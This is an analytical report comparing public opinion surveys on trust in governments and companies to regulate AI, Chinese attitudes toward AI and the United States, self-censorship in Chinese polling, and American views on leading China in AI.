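Pew's 2025 survey asked people about their own country as well as the three big powers. Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025) report in *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI* that a median of 55% trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively and 32% did not. Trust ranged from 89% in India, where 71% had "a lot" of trust, to 22% in Greece. Distrust was also more common than trust in Italy, Brazil and Argentina.

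In most of the countries, supporters of the governing party were more likely than others to trust their country to regulate AI. In the United States, two months into Donald Trump's second term, Poushter and colleagues found that 54% of Republicans and Republican leaners had this trust, compared with 36% of Democrats and Democratic leaners. People whose trust depends on who is in office may be happy for the state to have a lot of power over AI as long as their own party runs it.

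In five of the nine EU countries (Germany, the Netherlands, France, Hungary and Sweden), people's trust in the EU was within a point of their trust in their own country. Greeks trusted the EU 16 points more than they trusted Greece, while Poles trusted Poland 9 points more than the EU.

### Why polls disagree about Americans' trust

Ipsos asked a similar question in 30 countries between 21 March and 4 April 2025. Stanford HAI reports that an average of 54% trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly. Singapore was highest at 81%, and the United States was lowest at 31%.

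The Ipsos average is almost the same as Pew's median, but this is a coincidence. In the 21 countries that both surveys covered, the two figures differ by 14 points on average. Ipsos found less trust in 14 of them and more in six. Some of the gaps are very large:

| Country | Trust in own country (Pew) | Trust in own government (Ipsos) |
|---|---|---|
| India | 89% | 65% |
| Germany | 70% | 49% |
| Canada | 64% | 40% |
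| Hungary | 56% | 33% |
| Spain | 55% | 55% |
| Mexico | 50% | 67% |
| United States | 44% | 31% |
| Argentina | 33% | 61% |

The 13-point gap for the United States most likely arose because Pew asked about the country, while Ipsos asked about the government. Many Americans think well of their country but not of its government. News events cannot explain the gap, because Pew interviewed Americans between 24 and 30 March 2025, in the middle of the Ipsos fieldwork.

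Pew's other surveys support this explanation. In August 2024 and February 2026, it asked members of the same American panel about the US government by name, and both results were much closer to the Ipsos figure than to Pew's own 44%:

| Date | Pollster | Whom the question named | Americans who expressed trust or confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Pew | The US government | 29% |
| March 2025 | Pew | The United States | 44% |
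| March–April 2025 | Ipsos | Their government | 31% |
| February 2026 | Pew | The US government | 25% |

It is much more likely that the questions measured different things than that confidence in the government rose by 15 points and then fell by 19. Pew also asked about the United States alongside China and the EU, and the comparison with China, which only 13% of Americans trusted, may have made some of them more willing to trust their own country.

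Other differences between the surveys probably matter less. Ipsos asked whether the government would regulate AI "responsibly", while Pew asked whether it would do so "effectively". But Pew used "effectively" in all three of its surveys, so the wording cannot be why its own results vary. Ipsos also relies mostly on online panels, while Pew recruits Americans at random.

The difference between asking about a country and asking about its government cannot explain the results in Argentina or Mexico, where Ipsos found far more trust than Pew did. Pew interviewed people there face to face, while online panels in middle-income countries tend to contain more city dwellers and graduates. In Argentina, 23% also told Pew that they were not sure, but even among those with an opinion, only 43% trusted their country, compared with 61% in the Ipsos survey. Any ranking of countries that relies on only one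 of these surveys may be unreliable.

The overall direction of opinion is more reliable than the exact percentages. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys of American attitudes to AI. The percentages varied with the wording and answer options, but every survey found more negative views than positive ones. Similarly, none of the four results on trust shows a majority of Americans trusting their country or government to regulate AI.

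### What Americans think of their government and their companies

The February 2026 survey is the most useful one on domestic trust, because Pew asked the same 5,119 Americans about both the state and business. One question was how much confidence they had "in the U.S. government to regulate the use of artificial intelligence (AI) effectively". The other was about confidence "in U.S. companies to develop and use artificial intelligence (AI) responsibly". Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) gives the full answers, which have a margin of error of 1.6 points:

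| Confidence | US government | US companies |
|---|---|---|
| A great deal | 1% | 2% |
| Quite a bit | 4% | 6% |
| Some | 20% | 25% |
| Not too much | 41% | 38% |
| None | 26% | 21% |
| Not sure | 7% | 6% |

In total, 67% had little or no confidence in the government, and 59% had little or none in companies. At least 26% therefore lacked confidence in both (67 + 59 − 100), and the true figure is probably much higher. Pew, whose main funder is the Pew Charitable Trusts, takes no policy positions.

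*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) compares the results with those from August 2024, when Joe Biden was president. After power passed from the Democrats to the Republicans, the share of Democrats without confidence in the government rose from 54% to 74%, while the share of Republicans fell from 70% to 61%. Some of the distrust therefore seems to depend on which party is in power.

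Most of the distrust seems to have little to do with party, though. Even when their own party held the presidency, 54% of Democrats in 2024 and 61% of Republicans in 2026 lacked confidence in the government to regulate AI. An American politician's promise to put the right people in charge of AI therefore probably won't reassure most of their own voters.

Views of companies have also become partisan. In 2024, 59% of Democrats and 60% of Republicans lacked confidence in companies. By 2026 the figures were 65% and 53%, although the national total had not changed. A change of president should not affect these answers directly, because nobody elects the heads of AI companies. Perhaps Democrats now see the companies as allied with the Trump administration. If so, some of them may no longer distinguish much between the state and the companies, and may fear the two acting together.

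The 8-point difference does not show that Americans distrust the government more than companies, because the two questions had respondents judge them on different tasks. Someone could think that Congress will never pass a decent AI law and that companies will behave tolerably well without one, and still fear the companies more.

Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) avoids that problem by asking Americans whom they trust to use AI responsibly, so everyone is judged on the same task. AI companies had a net score of −14 and large technology companies −18. The federal government also scored lower than AI companies. The only positive scores were for respondents themselves (+16), family members (+7) and friends (+5). Americans do seem to trust AI companies slightly more than the government, but more of them distrust each than trust it.

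A Gallup-Bentley University survey found even less trust in business than Pew did. According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 27% of Americans trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025. Gallup asked about businesses in general, so respondents may have been thinking of their bank or employer as well as OpenAI. Among adults under 30, trust fell from 30% to 20% in a year, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%.

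### Whether Americans think the government is too weak or too powerful

The Civic Health and Institutions Project surveyed people in all 50 American states in 2025 and asked whether federal regulation of AI would go too far or not far enough. Stanford HAI reports that 41% answered "not far enough" and 27% "too far", with the rest unsure. In every state, more people worried about too little regulation than too much. A person who fears that the state will use AI to dominate its citizens might well worry about too much regulation, since it could give the state too much power over the technology.

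Most American distrust of the government on AI therefore looks like doubt that it will do enough. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a person can want strict rules for companies and also fear what the police will do with AI. Some of the 27% may dislike regulation only for economic reasons.

Questions about regulation are also a poor measure of fear of the state because of what people associate with AI. When Pew Research Center asked Americans for the first type of AI that came to mind, 29% mentioned chatbots, 8% robots or science fiction, and 1% technology companies. Too few mentioned surveillance for it to have its own category. People who think of ChatGPT when asked about regulating AI are probably judging whether the government can stop it from giving bad advice to teenagers, so their answers are weak evidence of whether they expect the government to spy on them.

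Questions about personal data come a little closer to measuring the fear of being watched. Gottfried and colleagues report that 71% of Americans expected AI to make their personal information less secure and only 3% expected it to become more secure. Among those who do not use chatbots, 54% said a major reason was concern about how their information would be used. But neither question specified who might misuse the information, so a respondent could have had in mind a hacker, an advertiser or the Federal Bureau of Investigation. Only the last would clearly be a case of the state using AI against its citizens.

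RAND asked who should run very capable AI, and the most common answer was "None of the above". This is better evidence of fear of domestic dominance, because whoever runs such a system would have power over everyone else. But RAND did not ask what people thought the government or the companies would do with it. To measure that fear, a pollster would have to describe the outcome, for example that a few AI companies become more powerful than elected governments, or that the police use AI to track everyone's movements.

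### Companies and governments outside the United States

Ipsos also asked people whether they trusted that companies using AI would protect their personal data. In 2025, 48% said they did, according to Stanford HAI. Twelve of the 30 countries surveyed are European and seven are in South, Southeast or East Asia, so this figure mostly reflects opinion outside North America.

On average, governments did slightly better than companies (54% to 48%), whereas Americans rated companies slightly higher. The contrast is suggestive at best, because protecting data is a narrower task than regulating AI, and people may hold companies to a higher standard on it after years of news about leaks. Countries also varied widely around the average, with trust in government at 81% in Singapore and 32% in Japan.

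Gallup's latest international survey is larger, but its main findings are about hopes for AI. Lau and Nugroho explain in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* that Gallup, in partnership with Microsoft, is asking about AI in more than 140 countries in 2026. Microsoft sells AI products, so it has an interest in the results, though this does not make them wrong.

In September, Gallup published findings from 37 countries. Chalfant (2026), in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*, reports that in 34 of them more adults had positive feelings about AI than negative ones. In 25 countries, most adults who were aware of AI thought it would improve their daily lives, but a majority expected it to be good for their country in only 18. So in at least seven countries there was a majority for the first view but not the second. This could be because people liked using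 AI but worried about who would control it, or because they worried about jobs.

*AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports that trust varied widely and that Western countries were especially worried. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports that Gallup calls this the "Paradox of the Worried West", because wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to be more afraid of the future. This worry could be about the government, the companies, a foreign power or the technology itself.

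Lippert reports that Pew's survey from the same month, which also covered 37 countries, found much more pessimism. The two surveys do not necessarily conflict, because Pew's pessimistic findings were about jobs and economic inequality. A person may expect AI to save them an hour a day and also to make the rich richer. Expecting more inequality is perhaps loosely related to fearing power concentration, but most people who expect more inequality do not expect the rich to rule them permanently.

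### Own country against the foreign powers

Pew's 2025 survey allows a comparison between trust in people's own country and trust in the two AI powers, although it does not include China. The percentages are for people who trusted each country to regulate AI effectively:

| Respondents in | Own country | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 89% | 64% | 27% |
| Indonesia | 74% | 54% | 64% |
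| Israel | 72% | 70% | 22% |
| Germany | 70% | 33% | 23% |
| Netherlands | 68% | 35% | 25% |
| Australia | 65% | 30% | 15% |
| Canada | 64% | 33% | 17% |
| South Africa | 64% | 50% | 57% |
| Turkey | 60% | 23% | 32% |
| United Kingdom | 57% | 37% | 24% |
| Hungary | 56% | 56% | 43% |
| South Korea | 55% | 58% | 21% |
| Spain | 55% | 34% | 31% |
| Sweden | 55% | 25% | 15% |
| Kenya | 54% | 62% | 61% |
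| Poland | 53% | 37% | 13% |
| Mexico | 50% | 24% | 38% |
| France | 47% | 21% | 17% |
| Nigeria | 46% | 79% | 79% |
| United States | 44% | – | 13% |
| Japan | 41% | 41% | 7% |
| Italy | 37% | 32% | 33% |
| Brazil | 36% | 35% | 32% |
| Argentina | 33% | 35% | 39% |
| Greece | 22% | 37% | 34% |

People trusted their own country more than they trusted China in 21 of the 25 countries. In 17 of the 24 countries other than the United States, they also trusted their own country more than they trusted the United States.

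Pew asked about people's own country rather than its government, which probably raised the home country's figure, since people seem to trust their country more than its government. A rough check is to replace Pew's figure for the home country with the Ipsos figure for its government. The home government still leads China in 19 of the 21 countries in both surveys, all except Hungary and South Africa. The lead over China is therefore unlikely to be just an effect of the wording.

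Poushter and colleagues found that distrust differed widely between countries. In Germany, 20% distrusted their own country, 56% the United States and 65% China. Since 70% trusted Germany, at least 35% must have both trusted Germany and distrusted China. Italians distrusted all three about equally (48% Italy, 52% the United States and 50% China), as did Brazilians (45% Brazil, 45% the United States and 46% China). Greeks distrusted their own country most of all, at 73%. Nigerians distrusted their own country (37%) more than the United States or China (11% each). They know their own government well and the other two mainly by reputation, and they may also doubt that their government has the money or the experts to regulate AI.

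Across the 24 countries outside the United States, trust in one's own country is almost uncorrelated with trust in China (about −0.04). If some nations were simply more distrustful than others, the two would be positively correlated. The correlation between trust in one's own country and trust in the United States is somewhat higher, at about 0.3.

Within countries, however, there are signs of more general distrust. People who were excited about AI were more likely than those who were concerned about it to trust both the foreign powers and their own country to regulate it. The link between excitement and trust in one's own country was strongest in Greece, where 51% of the excited and 16% of the concerned trusted Greece to regulate AI. Some of the concerned may think that nobody can control AI, so it would matter little to them which government was in charge.

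Americans are divided between the two attitudes. In Pew's March 2025 survey, 44% trusted their own country to regulate AI and 47% distrusted it, while 76% distrusted China. These totals imply that at least 23% distrusted both countries and at least 20% trusted the United States but distrusted China (44 + 76 − 100). The first group has reason to be uneasy about either country dominating AI, while the second could more easily accept American dominance as protection against China. The published totals do not show which group is larger, but Pew could work it out from the individual answers.

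## What people in China say about AI, the United States and loss of control

Pew's 2025 survey and the Public First poll did not include China. Other pollsters work there, but they usually ask about either foreign policy in general or AI as a product, and rarely both.

### How threatening uncontrolled AI seems

One exception is *Chinese Outlook on International Security* (2025), from the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The researchers surveyed adults in mainland China online on 1–11 July and 5–11 September 2025. They balanced the sample by sex, age, region and urban or rural residence, and kept 2,000 of the 2,162 responses as valid.

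Respondents rated how threatening 17 security challenges were to China, from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). The table gives ten of them:

| Rank | Challenge | Average rating | Rated "very high" or "relatively high" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | US-China strategic competition | 3.60 | 60% |
| 2 | International financial or economic crisis | 3.30 | 46% |
| 3 | Technological blockade and decoupling against China | 3.28 | 44% |
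| 4 | Taiwan Strait situation | 3.23 | 43% |
| 5 | False information and manipulation online | 3.21 | 42% |
| 7 | AI in nuclear, chemical and biological fields | 3.05 | 34% |
| 9 | Climate change | 3.01 | 32% |
| 13 | Uncontrolled general or super AI | 2.86 | 30% |
| 16 | Nuclear war | 2.66 | 25% |
| 17 | Terrorism | 2.63 | 23% |

Twice as many people saw a high threat in competition with the United States (17.2% "very high" and 42.5% "relatively high") as in uncontrolled AI (8.1% and 21.5%). The published percentages in each row add up to about 102.6%, so they slightly overstate the shares of respondents. Scaled to total 100%, the combined "high" shares are 58% for competition with the United States and 29% for uncontrolled AI.

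The item on uncontrolled AI is close to a question about loss of control, and it names no country, so respondents could answer it without taking a side. Respondents must have been judging how likely each threat was as well as how bad it would be, because nuclear war came 16th out of 17, and hardly anyone can believe that a nuclear war would do China little harm. Many of the 38% who gave uncontrolled AI a low rating may therefore think it is far off but would still be a catastrophe. A pollster would have to ask about likelihood and severity separately to find out.

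The rating for US-China competition is also hard to interpret, because people may have been thinking of tariffs, Taiwan or computer chips. The item on a technological blockade is more relevant, since the United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China. But fearing that a blockade will cut off China's access to technology is different from fearing that the United States will use AI to impose its will on China.

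Technology does not seem to dominate how Chinese people think about the relationship with the United States. When asked for the most important factor in it, 52% of respondents chose economic and trade interests and only 8% chose technological competition. Respondents also thought the United States had much less effect on their personal lives (2.28 out of 5) than on China's technological development (3.36). Similarly, most Americans in the Carnegie poll expected their own lives to stay the same or improve if China overtook the United States. In both countries, many people seem to see the other country as more of a problem for their nation than for themselves.

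### Views of the United States, and how news changes them

Respondents were much less divided about American intentions. The Center for International Security and Strategy found that 79% thought the United States was trying to contain China's development and rise, while 13% thought it wanted healthy competition and 15% cooperation for common prosperity. These figures add up to more than 100%, so people could evidently agree with more than one statement.

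People who believe the United States wants to hold China back have a reason to fear American dominance in AI, but they may not fear it. A Chinese engineer could believe that Washington is trying to contain China and still be confident that the effort will fail. Most respondents were optimistic about their country's strength, and more than two-thirds rated its technological security positively.

The survey also included an experiment on the effect of news. One group read nothing, while the others read positive, neutral or negative news reports about China–US trade. All four then answered questions about the United States, including an overall rating out of 100:

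| Group | Average rating of the United States | Difference from the group that read nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Read nothing | 40.67 | – |
| Positive news | 48.05 | +7.4 |
| Neutral news | 49.82 | +9.2 |
| Negative news | 35.27 | −5.4 |

Chance can produce larger differences when groups are smaller or individual ratings vary more. If each group had 500 people and the ratings had a standard deviation of 25 points, chance could produce differences of up to about 3 points. On those assumptions, all three kinds of news had a real effect, provided that the researchers assigned people to the groups at random. The gap between positive and neutral news could be due to chance, so the experiment does not show that neutral news works better.

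In the group that read nothing, 57% were unwilling to study, work or live in the United States, more than in any other group. This result is harder to explain, because the group that read negative news rated the United States lowest and would be expected to be the most reluctant to go there. The effects of the news reports may therefore be less consistent than the ratings suggest.

The experiment might also have slightly lowered the share who see a policy of containment, which was 79%. If the four groups were equal in size, three-quarters of respondents had just read a news report about trade between the two countries when they answered, and two of the three kinds of report made people friendlier.

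None of the reports was about AI. The experiment shows that short news reports can change how Chinese people rate the United States, but not whether a report about an American AI breakthrough would make them more afraid. Tsinghua could test this by using the same design with AI news and then asking about uncontrolled AI.

### Whether people want China to dominate or to share leadership

A telephone survey asked more directly about dominance, but in the world overall rather than in AI. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs, an American think tank, and the Carter Center, a non-profit organisation, commissioned it from the research institute NORC. Interviewers called mobile numbers at random and spoke to 1,002 adults in mainland China between 25 April and 16 June 2025.

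When asked "What kind of leadership role should China play in the world?" in NORC's *2025 Chicago Council Survey* (2025), 41% of Chinese adults wanted China to be the dominant leader, 48% wanted it to share leadership, and 11% wanted it to play no leadership role. *Chinese Public Divided on Whether Beijing Should Seek Shared Leadership or Global Dominance*, by Smeltz, Kafura and colleagues, describes this as a plurality for sharing. The margin of error is 4.1 points for a single percentage but nearly 8 points for the gap between sharing and dominance, so the 7-point lead could be due to chance. A safer conclusion is that most Chinese adults did not choose dominance, since 59% gave one of the other two answers.

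Graduates were less likely than the public as a whole to want China to dominate, with 35% choosing dominance and 57% preferring to share. About two-thirds of the respondents in NORC's table are graduates, far more than in the Chinese population. Unless NORC's weighting fully corrected for this, the true percentage who want China to dominate is probably higher than the reported 41%.

Americans seem to want dominance less. Smeltz and Dong, in *Chinese Public Values Global Leadership More than Americans Do*, compare the Chinese results with a 2023 survey in which 22% of Americans wanted their country to be the dominant leader and 66% wanted it to share leadership. Among Republicans, 36% chose dominance, not far below the Chinese figure. The surveys were two years apart, and Americans may have changed their minds since Donald Trump returned to office.

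About four in ten Chinese adults want China to be the dominant leader. This suggests that they don't object to dominance as such and that any fear they have of American dominance is actor-dependent, while the fears of the rest might be actor-neutral. The test is imprecise, because a country can lead the world without imposing its will on it. Some of those who chose dominance may have pictured China running international organisations and building railways, and would dislike the idea of a Chinese AI system that no other country could resist. Some of those who preferred shared leadership may have done so only because dominance is expensive.

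Only 17% of the respondents called the United States a friend to China, compared with 18% for Japan and 83% for Russia. Yet Kafura, Smeltz and colleagues report in *Chinese Public Wants a Balanced Approach to the United States* that 61% wanted China to combine friendly cooperation with limits on American power, depending on the circumstances. Another 23% wanted only friendly cooperation, and 15% wanted China to concentrate on limiting American power. Smeltz and Dong found that 60% of Americans also preferred a mixture.

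These views changed after the two governments announced a preliminary trade deal on 12 May, during the fieldwork. The share of respondents who called the United States a friend rose from 13% to 20%, and support for friendly cooperation alone rose from 18% to 28%. This fits the Tsinghua experiment, in which milder trade news also improved opinions of the United States. If hostility to Washington can soften within weeks, a single poll cannot show how long a fear of American AI would last.

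NORC also read out eight possible threats to China. The two that most people called major were a conflict with the United States over Taiwan (57%) and economic competition with the United States (55%). AI was not on the list, and NORC did not ask which country was ahead in AI. It did ask which was ahead in military power, and 31% named China, 29% the United States and 39% neither. These answers suggest that many Chinese people see the two countries as roughly level in military power, but they could still believe that American AI is better.

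### What elite students thought in 2024

In an older survey, from April 2024, two researchers affiliated with Peking University questioned 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking, China's two most prestigious universities. Of these students, 61% thought AI would not develop safely without cooperation between China and the United States, while 26% thought it would develop safely anyway.

The survey showed that many of China's future officials and engineers did not think China could achieve AI safety alone. This does not mean that the students trusted the United States. A person can think cooperation is necessary because they distrust the other side and want an agreement to restrain it.

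Most of the students were not very afraid of AI itself. Eighty percent thought it would do more good than harm, and only 17% agreed that it might threaten the existence of the human race. When they ranked possible causes of human extinction, AI came last, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. More of them opposed (43%) than supported (35%) a worldwide pause of at least six months in developing large AI systems.

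Half of the students expected AI to become more intelligent than humans, and 33% did not. AI has improved so much since then that these answers are now mainly of historical interest. The students also belonged to a small elite, so their answers did not represent the views of the whole country.

### Trust in AI

Chinese respondents are among the most positive about AI in every large international survey that includes them. Edelman's *Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads* (2025) reports an online poll of about 1,000 people in each of five countries, which the public relations firm ran in October 2025:

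| Country | Trust AI | Embrace its growing use | Reject its growing use | Expect people like them to be left behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 87% | 54% | 10% | 26% |
| Brazil | 67% | 35% | 24% | 32% |
| Germany | 39% | 16% | 42% | 49% |
| United Kingdom | 36% | 18% | 46% | 58% |
| United States | 32% | 17% | 49% | 54% |

These figures are about trust in the technology, not trust in Beijing, Washington or anyone else to regulate it.

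The exact level of Chinese trust is uncertain. Edelman's poll shows it up 9 points from 78% in November 2023. Between the two polls, Edelman's *Insights for the Technology Sector* (2025) reported 72%. Trust could have fallen 6 points and then risen 15, but differences between the samples may explain some of the change. The American figure was 32% in both 2025 reports.

Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, used a more demanding measure in the Melbourne and KPMG survey, asking whether people were willing to rely on what an AI system told them and to share information with it. In China, 68% were willing to trust AI by this measure, the fourth-highest figure among the 47 countries. The Chinese sample was more urban than the population, and 76% of it had a university degree. The researchers found that age and education could not explain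 the differences between countries.

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), University of Melbourne and KPMG's summary of the survey's Chinese results, reports that 67% of respondents were concerned about negative outcomes from AI, the lowest share of any country. Only 10% thought the risks outweighed the benefits. Job loss was at least as common a concern as any other in China, whereas people in most countries worried more about cybersecurity or losing human contact. The survey's list of risks did not include AI systems escaping human control.

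China was the only one of the 17 countries that the researchers surveyed in both 2022 and 2024 where average worry about AI fell. But Chinese respondents became less willing to rely on AI and less convinced that it was trustworthy. Perhaps more of them had used it and found it less impressive, but also less frightening, than they had expected.

### Whether the optimism is really fear of being left behind

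An essay in the magazine Asterisk argues that many people misread these surveys, because in China enthusiasm for a new technology can be a form of fear. The argument begins with the 1990s, when the government closed or restructured state-owned companies. By the end of 1999, more than 24 million workers had lost their jobs in the state sector, especially in the industrial northeast. Many also lost the housing, medical care and schools that their employers had provided. Meanwhile, people in the southeast were getting rich.

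According to the essay, Chinese society learned from this that nobody can stop such a change and that the state will not rescue those who adapt too slowly. The essay uses the anthropologist Xiang Biao's phrase "last bus" to describe the fear that anyone who misses the current opportunity will lose everything. People once saw English lessons as the last bus, and later computer programming. In 2023, more than 250,000 people paid for basic courses on AI. On this view, someone who tells a pollster that AI is beneficial may do so because they think it is inevitable and are afraid to miss it.

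Asterisk cites two main figures for Chinese enthusiasm about AI. The first, that more than 85% of Chinese respondents see AI as more beneficial than harmful, comes from the AI Index. Stanford HAI compiles that index from other organisations' polls, so the figure is not a separate survey. The second is that 73% are willing to trust AI at work, which is a narrower measure than the 68% for AI in general.

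The essay is right that some of the questions are ambiguous. Gillespie and colleagues asked how far people "accept/approve" of the use of AI, and 92% of Chinese respondents did so at least moderately. A worker who hates AI but sees no alternative could honestly say she accepts it. Edelman's question about trust in AI is also ambiguous, because trusting AI could mean believing that it gives accurate answers or that it will be good for society.

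Other questions in the same surveys are harder to reconcile with hidden fear. Gillespie and colleagues asked separately how optimistic, excited and worried people felt. In China, more than 80% felt optimistic and a similar share felt excited, but only 43% felt worried. At least 23% therefore felt both optimistic and worried (80 + 43 − 100), so the mixed feelings the essay describes do exist. But if fear were the main reason for Chinese enthusiasm, we would expect worry to be more common in China than in other countries, and it was less common.

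Edelman asked whether "people like me" would be left behind by generative AI or gain a lot from it. Only 26% of Chinese respondents expected to be left behind. Even among the poorest quarter of them the figure was 36%, compared with 47% among the richest quarter of Americans. These results don't contradict the essay, because Edelman asked what people expect to happen, not why they use AI. A clerk who spends her evenings learning to use chatbots because she is afraid of losing her job may well expect to gain from AI, since she believes she has learned to use it in time.

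Another Edelman result is the best evidence for the essay. Among Chinese respondents who trust AI, 85% agreed that generative AI is "being forced upon me whether I want it or not". In the other four countries, between 44% and 49% of those who trust AI agreed. Since 87% of Chinese respondents trust AI, about 74% of the Chinese sample both trust it and feel it is being forced on them (0.87 × 0.85).

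That figure may be too high, because some people tend to agree with whatever a pollster puts to them. Edelman's Chinese respondents gave high ratings to almost everything. When the firm asked whom they trusted to tell the truth about generative AI, every group it asked about scored at least 80%. Even online influencers scored 84%, compared with 27% in the United States. Agreement with a statement about being forced to use AI may partly reflect the same habit. The question about being left behind avoids this problem, because respondents had to choose between two opposite statements.

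The evidence therefore supports a weaker version of the argument. Many Chinese people probably feel that they have to use AI, and surveys that report only trust or acceptance miss this. But most of them also seem to expect real benefits. Pollsters could test this more sharply by asking whether people would be relieved if AI stopped improving everywhere. Someone who uses AI only for fear of being left behind would be relieved, while a real enthusiast would be disappointed. Pollsters could also compare the northeast, which suffered most in the 1990s, with the southeast.

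Asterisk also quotes a saying that Chinese leaders have long applied to China: those who fall behind get beaten. A person who thinks this way about AI might support faster development without liking the technology, because they fear what a stronger United States would do. That would be an actor-dependent fear, and a high score for trust in AI would hide it. None of these surveys asked people in China whether they would accept more risk to stay ahead of the United States.

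### How list experiments measure self-censorship

All of these results depend on people in China answering sincerely. Smeltz and colleagues warn that respondents may censor themselves, but add that other organisations' surveys have found similar patterns in Chinese opinion on international issues. This is only partly reassuring, because the surveys would also agree if people gave every pollster the same safe answer.

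Researchers can estimate self-censorship with a list experiment, which lets people reveal a sensitive opinion without individually admitting to it. Suppose a pollster wants to know how many people worry that the government will use AI to watch them. She randomly divides 2,000 respondents into two groups of 1,000. The first group sees three harmless statements, such as "I used a chatbot last week", and each person says only how many are true for them. The second group does the same with a fourth statement added, "I worry that the government will use AI to watch people like me".

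If the first group's average is 1.60 and the second's is 1.95, the extra statement must have added 0.35 per person, so about 35% of people have this worry, although the pollster cannot tell which ones. If only 15% admit to it when she asks them directly, the 20-percentage-point difference is an estimate of self-censorship.

The method is less precise than a direct question. In this example, if the answers have a standard deviation of 0.9, the margin of error on the 35% is about 8 points, compared with about 2 points for a direct question to 1,000 people. It also doesn't protect people for whom all four statements are true, because answering "four" reveals their opinion, so researchers try to choose harmless statements that are rarely all true of the same person.

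Political scientists have used list experiments in China to study support for the government. Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg reported in 2019 that direct questions in an online survey overstated support for the regime by about 25 percentage points. In 2024, Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick reported that more than 90% of their respondents supported the Communist Party when asked directly, but only 50% to 70% did so in list experiments.

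### Which answers self-censorship could distort

The 25-point figure comes from experiments on support for the regime, where an honest answer could be dangerous. Many questions about AI carry much less risk, so it would be a mistake to subtract 25 points from every Chinese poll result.

Answers that amount to a judgement of the government are the most likely to be inflated. In the Melbourne and KPMG survey, for example, 69% of Chinese respondents thought current safeguards on AI were sufficient, compared with 43% across all 47 countries. If direct questions overstated this opinion by as much as they overstate support for the regime, the true Chinese figure would be 44%, about the same as the international average. This is only an illustration, because complaining about AI rules is probably safer than criticising the Party.

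Agreeing that the United States wants to contain China is also a safe answer, because Chinese officials say the same. But even if the poll overstated agreement by 25 points, 54% would still agree, and Chinese people have seen enough tariffs and export controls to hold this view sincerely. Self-censorship could also explain part of the change after the trade deal in May 2025, because calling the United States a friend is safer when the two governments are getting on better.

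It is unclear which answer to the question about dominance was the safe one. Smeltz and Dong note that Chinese diplomats spent years using combative language but now talk of a "shared future for mankind". A cautious respondent who had noticed the change would choose shared leadership, and the true share who want dominance would then be above 41%. Another might think it more patriotic to say that China should dominate. A list experiment could settle whether caution changed the answers, and the question would be fairly easy to adapt for one.

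Self-censorship probably has little effect on the ratings of uncontrolled AI. Respondents can give a high or low rating without criticising anyone in power, and the item does not suggest that the AI would be Chinese. Some people may see pessimism about AI as unpatriotic when the government is promoting it, so actual fear may be somewhat higher than the ratings show, and actual trust in AI products somewhat lower. But 56% of Chinese employees in the Melbourne survey admitted using AI in ways that broke their employers' rules, so respondents were willing to give embarrassing answers about AI.

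Pollsters' caution may be a bigger problem than respondents' caution. Edelman asked people in Brazil, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States whether they trusted government leaders and regulators to tell the truth about AI, but did not ask people in China. The Chicago Council asked only about foreign policy to avoid sensitive domestic subjects. As a result, these surveys contain almost nothing about whether Chinese people fear that their own government will use AI to dominate them.

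In the 2024 student survey, more students chose surveillance as the most concerning risk from AI (27%) than chose any other risk. They did so even though they had to use their WeChat accounts to receive payment, which gave them some reason to be careful. However, the question did not specify who would be watching, so some of them may have been thinking of companies or a foreign power.

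## Whether Americans want to race China or slow down

Pollsters have asked Americans several times whether they would accept more danger from AI to stay ahead of China. The answers are easy to misread because people can want the United States to lead without wanting to race. One person might want it to lead out of national pride, while another might not care about leading but fear what Beijing would do with a lead. Neither supports racing unless they would also accept more risk from AI to keep the United States ahead.

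### How much Americans care about leading

In June 2026, Pew Research Center asked Americans how important it was for their country to be the world's leader in developing AI. 22% answered "extremely important", 21% "very", 34% "somewhat", 13% "not too" and 9% "not at all". Pew combines the top two answers, so its headline figure is 43%. Party and age made a big difference:

| Group | Extremely or very important | Not too or not at all important |
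|---|---|---|
| All adults | 43% | 22% |
| Republicans and Republican leaners | 54% | 14% |
| Democrats and Democratic leaners | 34% | 29% |
| Aged 18–29 | 26% | 36% |
| Aged 30–49 | 37% | 25% |
| Aged 50–64 | 51% | 16% |
| Aged 65 and over | 56% | 11% |

Adults under 30 were the only group in Pew Research Center's published figures in which more people thought US leadership in AI unimportant than thought it very or extremely important. Men (50%) and graduates (50%) were more likely than women (36%) and people without a degree (39%) to think it very or extremely important.

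The 72% whom RAND found in spring 2025, rating the importance of American leadership at 6 or more out of 10, looks much stronger.

Most of the difference comes from which answers each organisation counted. RAND counted people who chose 6, just above the middle of the scale, while Pew left out everyone who answered "somewhat important". Adding them would raise Pew's figure to 77%, a little above RAND's. If RAND had counted only the people who chose 9 or 10, its figure would have been 45%, close to Pew's 43%.

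The two surveys still differ at the top of the scale, where 37% gave RAND a 10 but only 22% told Pew that leadership was extremely important. People with strong feelings often pick the end of a numerical scale, so some of those who chose 10 might have answered "very important" in Pew's survey. Americans may also have come to care less about leadership in the year between the surveys.

RAND found that people who said they were more familiar with AI rated American leadership as more important, even after controlling for sex, education and age. But they were not clearly more worried about Chinese leadership. RAND suggests that people want their country to lead because they see opportunities in the technology, while their worry about China comes from their general view of China.

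In summer 2026, the Ronald Reagan Institute's *U.S. National Survey of Foreign Policy Attitudes* (2026) found that 75% of Americans were concerned about China developing more advanced AI than the United States, with 45% extremely concerned and 30% somewhat concerned. The total was 78% a year earlier, but only half of the 1,254 respondents in 2026 were asked the question, so the fall could easily be due to chance.

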